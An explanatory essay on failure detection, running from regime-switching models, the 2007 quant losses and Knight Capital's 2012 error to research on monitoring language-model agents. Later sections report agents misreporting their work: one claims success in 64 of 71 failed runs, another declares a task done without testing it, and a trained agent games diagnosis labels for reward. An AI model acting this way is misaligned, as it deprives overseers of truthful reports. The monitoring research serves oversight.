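The hidden state *s* determines the average *μ* and the standard deviation *σ*, and *ε* is random noise. Moves between states have fixed probabilities. This equation simplifies Hamilton's model, which also let each observation depend on earlier ones. When Hamilton applied his model to the American economy, one state had average growth of about 1.2% a quarter and the other an average decline of about 0.4%. The model's dates for the second state closely matched recognised recessions.

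An agent can update the probability of each state daily. Let returns average zero, with a standard deviation of 1% on calm days and 3% on turbulent ones. A calm day has a 2% chance of leading to a turbulent one, and a turbulent day has a 90% chance of leading to another. If the agent gives turbulence a 5% probability today, its forecast for tomorrow is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 6.4%.

If the market falls by 3% tomorrow, the probability of turbulence rises to 55%, because that return is about 18 times as likely under turbulence as under calm. If the market falls another 2% the next day, the probability reaches 67%. This would be the same calculation as Shiryaev's test if turbulence could never end.

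Charts of past regimes can make the method look faster than it is, because analysts often draw them using later data that an agent would not have had at the time. The model also has to fit every new event into one of its existing states. Even a high probability of turbulence is not enough for the agent to decide whether to sell or wait.

### August 2007: many funds, one response

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that had made steady profits for years suffered record losses. The funds used computer models to buy some shares and sell others short in equal amounts, so that moves in the whole market would hardly affect them. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' positions, so they used the simple strategy described earlier as a stand-in. The leveraged figures assume that the shares bought and the shares sold short were together worth eight times a fund's capital.

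| Day | Strategy's return | With leverage | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

By Thursday evening, the strategy's three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on its behaviour in 2006. A CUSUM with the van's settings, *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, would have raised an alarm on Wednesday evening. Diagnosing the cause was harder, because the same losses could mean either that the strategy had stopped working or that somebody was selling in a hurry.

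Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. In their account, selling the shares it owned and buying back those it had borrowed moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds cut their own positions, which caused more losses, until the selling stopped and prices rebounded on Friday.

The figures below apply these returns to a fund that began Tuesday with $100 million.

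| What the fund did | Capital on Friday evening |
|---|---|
| Kept all its positions | $92.6 million |
| Halved them before Thursday's opening | $89.2 million |
| Closed them all before Thursday's opening | $84.6 million |
| Closed them all after Thursday's close | $74.9 million |

Keeping the positions looks best only in hindsight, and Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut risk "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". If Friday had repeated Thursday's loss, the first fund would have ended with $66 million, and its lenders might not have let it keep its positions that long.

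Selling was prudent for one fund because a single fund's sales have little effect on prices. If those sales cost the strategy 0.1%, a fund with fourfold leverage loses 0.4% of its capital. If 20 such funds make the same sales at once and the effects add up, each loses 8%, which may force another round of selling. A similar problem occurred during the blackout, when too many Waymo taxis sent requests for help at once.

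Some evidence available at the time pointed to forced selling. The wider market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, while the strategy lost the most on medium-sized companies. These funds tend to prefer them, since the smallest companies are hard to trade in bulk and the largest offer little profit. A fund that monitored where its losses came from could have inferred from this that others were selling the same positions. But it still would not have known how much selling was left, so borrowing less beforehand was the more reliable protection.

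The same strategy showed hardly any effect in August 1998, when Russia's default caused heavy losses for the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms ran both kinds of business then, and that such strategies used less money and less borrowing. A fund that had studied only the 1998 crisis would have concluded that trouble in credit markets did not affect it.

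Khandani and Lo stress that their explanation is a hypothesis based on indirect evidence. Their second paper under the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), uses records of individual trades. It finds signs that the selling began in July, with a short burst on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, traders who normally profit by buying from hurried sellers also appear to have withdrawn. Khandani and Lo had written in 2007 that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even those directly involved might have known only part of it.

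### Knight Capital: the wrong remedy

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million because of a software error on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg remained in the software after Knight stopped using it in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old function's activation flag. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

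On the morning of 1 August, the failure developed as follows:

1. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
2. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing told it that the customers' orders were complete.
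3. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades, but could not quickly tell where it came from.
4. Technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then activated Power Peg too, and the problem grew.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of others. The SEC's press release gives more than 4 million as the number of orders sent, but the SEC's full order gives that figure for completed trades and puts the orders sent only in the "millions".

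Undoing the latest change is often a good first response, because it is often the cause. Here the fault was that one of the eight servers had not received the change. Comparing the servers would have shown this, since only the one with the old code was misbehaving. The e-mails also included the name of the function responsible, but staff did not use them for diagnosis even after the market had opened.

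Knight could have stopped the damage without diagnosing the fault. A check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have detected the fault almost immediately. Knight's account for unmatched trades also had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router. If the unwanted positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within a second.

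The SEC also found that technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If disconnecting the router for ten minutes would have cost $1 million in lost business, the cost rule for switching to a fallback would justify disconnecting it once the probability of such a fault passed 1%.

Knight had received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether other systems could send faulty orders for other reasons.

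### Limits and kill switches inside the firm

Knight had broken SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to a market. The rule requires controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the firm, orders with implausible prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. The firm must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

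The European Union's equivalent for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, requires a *kill switch* that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at every venue where it trades. The firm must also monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. At Knight's average rate, five seconds would have added about $12 million in unwanted positions, so an alert to a person is too slow to replace an automatic limit.

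A kill switch also leaves completed trades in place. It would have stopped Knight's positions from growing, but the firm would still have had to sell whatever it had already bought. Stopping can increase the risk if it interrupts a pair of trades meant to offset each other. Suppose an agent buys $100 million of one stock and the switch cancels its order to sell $100 million of a similar one. The agent is then fully exposed to changes in the first stock's price. Its fallback should specify what to do with open positions as well as how to stop new orders.

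### Halting the whole market

American exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 pm or later |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

A halt gives traders time to check whether prices reflect news or forced selling, and gives buyers time to arrive. But market-wide halts are triggered by falls in an index, not by losses in one crowded strategy. They would not have helped in August 2007, because the index rose on the first two days of losses and fell by less than 3% on the third.

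The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The index never fell by 13%, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. The evidence is limited because exchanges were reviewing their own system and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

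The main objection is that a limit can speed up the selling it is meant to contain. When the index is down 6%, a trader who must sell today may sell immediately for fear of being locked in at 7%. If many traders do this, their sales push the index to the limit. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this *magnet effect* in a theoretical model in 1994.

China's experience in January 2016 seems to fit the theory. Its new system paused trading after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the system. These events suggest that a second limit so close to the first gives traders a reason to rush to sell when trading resumes. However, prices might have fallen steeply anyway, so the two days do not show how much of the selling the limits caused.

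### Trading by AI agents

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, considered what more autonomous AI might do in markets. It warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and respond to stress in the same way, as the funds appear to have done in 2007. It also said that a model might learn that it profits from periods of stress and act to make them more likely.

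The Committee described risks and did not report a crisis caused by AI agents. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, found in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI.

A firm cannot test for the Bank's first concern by running its agent on past prices, because this will not show what happens when many similar agents receive the same alarm. The firm would have to simulate a market in which other agents hold the same positions, then force one of them to sell.

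## Language-model agents that act through tools

An agent built on a large language model may repair a database and then book a flight, and nobody can list beforehand everything those tasks will depend on. Designers can set limits in advance on a trading agent's orders because it places only a few known kinds.

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and the record so far, writes some reasoning and issues a *tool call*, such as a terminal command or a click on a web page. The tool returns an observation, such as a list of files, an error message or a screenshot. The agent adds this to the record and chooses its next call. The loop ends when the model marks the task complete or reaches a step limit.

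The delivery van has a predicted trip time of 18 minutes, and PLANEX stored the facts that each step of a plan should make true. A language-model agent that saves a report to a folder seldom writes down that it expects the folder to accept new files, though it has learned from its training data that folders usually do. A monitor therefore has no stated expectation to compare with the observation. If the command fails, the error message serves as the residual, but a command that runs normally and does the wrong thing produces no signal unless somebody checks the result.

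### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, uncover these unwritten assumptions by working backwards from successful runs. Their system, AGNI, breaks one assumption and checks that the task is still possible. The language model GPT-5.5 does most of the work:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
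2. GPT-5.5 compares the attempts with a reference solution and lists the assumptions behind them, with evidence for each.
3. It proposes small changes that would break an assumption. A change may affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do or how the environment responds.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution. The instructions and the standard for success stay the same.
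5. AGNI runs both reference solutions. The new one has to pass and the old one has to fail.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight more times and has to succeed at least once.
7. GPT-5.5 reads those attempts. AGNI rejects the change if any run succeeded without adapting, or if any run tried to cheat.

In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background. Successful runs used the standard command nohup, so AGNI replaced it with a version that blocks the server from launching. Starting the server without nohup still works. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle, left it out and passed every test. In another run, the same model kept trying commands with nohup and never got the server to work.

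Singh and colleagues made 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections and had seven models attempt each task five times. The table gives success rates for the 140 pairs from the Endless Terminals collection. The last column gives the share of runs on changed tasks in which the agent repeated a failed approach or tried a variant that relied on the same broken assumption.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Runs with a repeated failure |
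|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% |

Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first collection, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better. For example, GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by five percentage points on the original tasks but trailed it by 12 on the changed ones.

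The size of the drop depends on how AGNI selects its changes. It discards any change that leaves the old reference solution working, so the figures measure how agents cope with changes that break that solution, not how often software updates will break a company's agent. The last two steps also give GPT-5.5 an advantage over the other models, because they guarantee that it can solve every changed task at least some of the time. The assumptions came from GPT-5.5's runs, but the other models evidently share them, because at least 90% of each model's runs used the component that AGNI had altered.

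### From noticing a change to revising the plan

Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions described the change but gave no advice on handling it. Agents regained 71.7% of the lost success on average, ranging from 59% to 82% across models. This recovery is consistent with agents mostly failing to notice changes, but it does not isolate noticing from the later steps, because an agent that knows about a change from the start also avoids building its strategy on the broken assumption.

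To find where runs went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read each run on a changed task and mark how far the agent got.

| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed what had changed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy and cleared the obstacle | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised changes equally often. But in about a quarter of its runs, Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong and never diagnosed the problem. GPT-5.5 completed 96% of tasks when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis, compared with 68% when it revised without one. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%.

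The comparison is uneven because GPT-5.5 ran with a high reasoning budget and Grok-4.20 ran with no reasoning. Reasoning clearly matters for some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of changed tasks at low reasoning and 61.9% at high, although Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at high than at medium.

The choice of judge is a further weakness. GPT-5.5 built the tasks, took the test and labelled the stages, including those of its own runs. Its judgement affects the stage labels but not the success rates, because fixed scripts decide whether a run passes. GPT-5.5 also knew whether each run had passed when it labelled the stages. It was told to rely on evidence within the run, but knowing the outcome may still have made it more likely to label a successful run as containing a diagnosis, which would exaggerate the link between diagnosis and success. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their checks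 cannot remove every bias of this kind.

Some changes produce no error message. One task asks the agent to count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO in a set of log files. AGNI stored the logs in a different encoding, so an ordinary search found none of the three words. In one run, GPT-5.5 flagged the zeros as suspicious, repeated the search and still reported zero for all three. GPT-5.4-mini, the weaker model, inspected the raw bytes in one of its runs, identified the encoding and found 4, 3 and 8 lines. In a different task, GPT-5.5 built a program, confirmed that the file existed and declared the job finished without running it. The program could not run because of a setting AGNI had added. Routinely testing the result would have exposed both changes, even if the agent didn't know what AGNI had done.

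### Training agents to adapt

Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding each attempt that passed. Every trained version in the table used 8,000 tasks.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
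| Half ordinary tasks, half changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with the agent naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training made the agent better at the job but widened the gap between original and changed tasks from 29 to 46 percentage points. Replacing half the training tasks with changed ones more than doubled success on changed tasks the agent had not seen, with little or no loss on the original ones. In the last version, the agent had to label every command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

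The benefit was much smaller on tasks from another collection, where success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0%. AGNI generated the changes in both the training and test sets, so the agent may partly have learned what AGNI's changes tend to look like.

Rewarding the agent directly for good habits worked less well. One scheme gave a bonus for trying new fixes after a failure, provided the agent had first labelled a step as diagnosis or revision. The agent used such a label after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. But the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17% to 41%, and success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The scheme could check the label and the command but not whether the diagnosis was right.

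### A planted answer that agents ignore

The agents in AGNI's tests usually ran into the change because it blocked their way. Agents may respond very differently to information they could do without. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench (terminal tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated e-mail, calendars and similar apps, it was a command whose documentation says that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

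The table gives the range across the models gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A trained on terminal tasks. Using the solution means at least opening the file or calling the command.

| Benchmark | Runs that came across the solution | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

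Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", the tendency to investigate unexpected but relevant observations. But the agents could also have seen the file, taken it for a leaked answer or a trap, and left it alone, in which case the low figures would reflect good judgment.

To test this, Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to analyze what agents wrote in the three turns after they came across a solution they never used. They found no run in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 5% of these runs. On SWE-Bench Verified, over 96% of the runs contained no mention of the solution. The paper's main text overstates how general this silence was. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the file in 45% of the runs in which it didn't use the solution, and GLM-4.7 did so in 20%, but both then carried on without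 opening it.

Four further results from gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench point towards inattention:

- The standard prompt already told agents to investigate every file they discovered, so leaving this one unopened went against an instruction.
- Use of the solution rose from 11% of runs with little reasoning to 37% with a lot. A deliberate refusal should not fade as a model thinks longer.
- Agents used the solution no more often when it was in a file called README.md, which does not look like a leaked answer.
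- When agents came across the file, a message asking whether anything they had seen might be relevant raised use from 37% to 53%.

These results don't fully rule out that agents noticed the shortcuts and chose not to use them. A model's written reasoning may omit its real reasons, particularly if training has taught it to solve problems itself and ignore shortcuts without mentioning them. Agents may also have read the extra message as permission to use the shortcut. The evidence for inattention is strong on Terminal-Bench but weaker on AppWorld, where using a command that gives the answer looks much more like cheating. A cleaner test would plant useful information that nobody could object to using, such as a note that a service has moved to a new address.

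Adding a dedicated file editor to the basic terminal improved success on SWE-Bench Verified but made agents less likely to use a planted solution they had come across. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing straight away and examine their surroundings less. They also tried three kinds of extra training, one of which removed and restored files during a task to imitate a changing environment, but none increased use of the planted solutions.

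### Recovery without outside help

Agents often correct their own mistakes, so an alarm at every error would interrupt many runs that were about to recover. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of web and desktop tasks. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label.

In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and was back on the airline's site three steps after that. Agents recovered unaided from 55% of errors in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks. This difference may be mostly because another model performed the web tasks and those recordings had no screenshots to confirm a recovery. On the desktop, the rate ranged from 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 66%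 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

When agents recovered from an error, they typically took two steps on the desktop and three on the web. They usually recognised the error within about a step, but correcting it took anywhere from almost no time to dozens of steps, and the slowest recovery took 78 steps. These timings cover only errors that agents eventually fixed, so they do not show that agents recognise errors quickly in general.

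A desktop error initially has a 55% chance of resolving itself. At least half of the recoveries happen within two steps, so an error that remains after two steps has at most about a 38% chance of resolving itself. This suggests that when outside help is expensive or disruptive, it is reasonable to give an agent two steps before anyone intervenes, provided that it cannot do anything irreversible in the meantime.

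Agents often recover from an error and still fail the task. They completed 60% of tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from some and 21% when they recovered from none. Partial recovery requires at least two errors, so those runs may have been harder to begin with. Agents also recovered from 76% of later errors that resembled one they had already fixed, but from only 48% of those of a different type. They may have learned from the first correction, or some types of error may just be easy to fix.

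Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, that estimates from the last few steps whether an agent will recover from an error. Depending on the model, it identified 59–75% of the errors that persisted, and 70–72% of its warnings were correct. They did not intervene in response to the warnings, so it remains unknown whether doing so would have helped the agents complete more tasks.

### Monitoring the agent from outside

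Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found in *CURA* that asking an agent whether it has failed, the easiest way to detect failure, hardly works. They ran an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop work. It completed 290 and failed 71. In 64 of the failures, it ended by claiming success, and it never declared that it had failed, although it had a command for doing so. The agent was often more candid in its reasoning during failed runs. In one, it wrote "I've been going in circles" but later reported that the task was done.

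CURA watches the agent without changing it. It works as follows:

1. After every step, it calculates six signals. They cover phrases such as "not working" in the recent reasoning, the amount of text the model produced, how unusual the step was for that type of action, how far the next screen differed from a simple forecast, how the agent's visits were spread over different screens, and how new the current screen was.
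2. It expresses each signal in standard deviations from normal and adds them up, with higher values indicating more risk.
3. It feeds the total into a CUSUM like the van's, also with *k* = 0.5, which raises the alarm.

The first two steps produce a description of a normal run, which the agent does not provide. As in novelty detection, this description is based only on successful runs. The method then sets the alarm threshold using a separate set of successful runs that were not used to build the signals. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it as long as there is 95% confidence that no more than a chosen share of successful runs, such as 10%, would set off an alarm. With 100 runs in this separate set, at most four may set off an alarm, so the actual false-alarm rate tends to be below the 10% limit.

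At the 10% budget, CURA raised an alarm in 30 of the 71 failed runs (42.3%) and 19 of the 290 successful ones (6.6%). About three in five alarms therefore came from runs that failed. If the agent failed on only 2% of tasks, that share would fall to about one in nine at the same alarm rates. In the failed runs that CURA caught, the alarm typically came 31 steps before the end.

Failed runs tend to be long, which accounts for much of CURA's ability to detect them. At the 10% budget, an alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps caught 34% of failures, while CURA caught 41% on runs it had not used for calibration. At a 20% budget, the step alarm caught 47% and CURA caught 56%. At 5%, an alarm based on the amount of text the model produced worked slightly better than CURA.

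CURA caught 61% of failures in tasks spanning several applications, where the agent tends to struggle for a long time before failing. It caught 22% in the web browser and none in document editing or the media player, where the agent usually fails quickly and without visible struggle. CURA cannot detect a wrong belief if the agent acts on it smoothly. In one document task, the agent correctly followed a plan that contained wrong assumptions about the required style. It scored 0.99 out of 1 with a corrected plan, compared with 0.29 without the correction, and its behaviour looked normal in both cases.

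### Checks that know the task

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a single-author preprint, takes a similar approach with small models on simpler tasks. Its main monitor learns from healthy runs to predict measurements of an agent's next step, including its wording, its tool use and the model's uncertainty about the words it generates. The monitor keeps a CUSUM of the prediction errors for each group of measurements and raises an alarm based on the largest one.

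Dubey calibrated this monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and then moved it to Llama 3.1 8B on matching tasks. There it ranked failed runs above healthy ones 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked the runs correctly 89% of the time. Changing the model also hurt CURA, whose false-alarm rate tripled when a stronger model did the planning. A company that replaces the model inside its agent therefore has to collect new healthy runs before it can trust the old alarm.

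Dubey compared the monitor with short programs that check facts about the task. One uses the results returned by the agent's tools to recalculate the total the agent reports. Another checks that the agent made every tool call the task requires.

| | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

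Dubey wrote these checks after studying failures in the same data used to test them, which makes their results there look better than they should. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. The checks also worked on Llama without adjustment, because a correct total does not depend on which model calculates it.

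The advantage of these checks depends on the designer knowing that the task ends in a total, which results belong in it and which calls are necessary. In effect, the designer writes down a few of the assumptions that the agent leaves unstated. This is practical for an agent that processes the same kind of invoice every day, but much harder for one that takes any request.

The methods miss different failures, as results from both studies show.

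| Failure | Behavioural monitors | Deterministic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Long struggle with repeated actions | Often caught | Caught only if a check covers the result |
| Agent stops without giving an answer | Missed by Dubey's monitor | 7 of 7 caught by checking for an answer |
| Invented figures | 1 of 3 caught | 26 of 26 caught in runs designed to provoke them |
| Plausible but wrong data from a tool | Missed | Missed |

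A deterministic check of a total cannot catch an agent that correctly adds up the wrong numbers. Only an outside reference would reveal the error. Dubey also tested a second language model as a judge. It caught every run in which the agent had abandoned its goal, but only 18% of the runs with corrupted data. The behavioural monitor caught all the corrupted-data runs on the same tasks.

### Repair after an alarm

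An early alarm helps only if a person or system can act on it. The simplest response is to stop the agent. Kumar and colleagues report that stopping at every alarm would have reduced the text their agent produced by 28%, but false alarms would have lowered its success rate from 80% to 72%.

The researchers also tested using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to correct the agent. When CURA raised an alarm, Opus read the task, the plan and the recent steps, then gave the agent a short correction or made it plan again, at most twice per run. They used the 20% false-alarm budget, which produces more alarms than the 10% budget. In reruns of 70 failed tasks, Opus stepped in on 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded.

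Some of those tasks would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Having Claude Opus 5 plan all 70 tasks from the beginning also rescued 23, so intervening only after alarms rescued as many tasks while providing help on about half of the 70. Interventions can also hurt performance. CURA had raised false alarms on 46 tasks that the agent originally completed, and eight of these failed when Kumar and colleagues reran them with the supervisor. The net gain of 15 tasks raised the success rate from 80.3% to 84.5%.

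Dubey's repair experiment included the control this one lacked. When a check failed, the program returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Each figure below is the average of three attempts at 55 failed runs.

| What the agent received | Runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Another attempt with no information | 16% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
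| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The failed check and the values it found | 36% |

In Dubey's comparison of repairs, trying again would by itself have produced a third of the best result. After correcting for the number of repairs compared, only the advantage of telling the agent which check had failed remains statistically convincing. This repair raised overall success from 52% to 73% and spoiled no correct runs, because the checks had raised no false alarms. Also giving the agent the values, which often included the correct total, brought no further improvement. AGNI's agents likewise regained most of their lost success from a description of what had changed, without advice on how to respond.

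Retrying doesn't help when the tool itself is broken, because the agent gets the same bad result each time. In Dubey's tests with broken tools, the useful response was to give up after 10 steps instead of 30 and pass the problem on. If the problem goes to a person, staff can reach their limits, as Waymo's remote staff did in the blackout, because one faulty service can set off alarms in every agent that uses it. The agent also needs a safe way to wait. AESOP's drone had to keep its recovery paths open while it waited for a slower model's decision. A software agent can usually just pause, but it has to do so before an action such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file.
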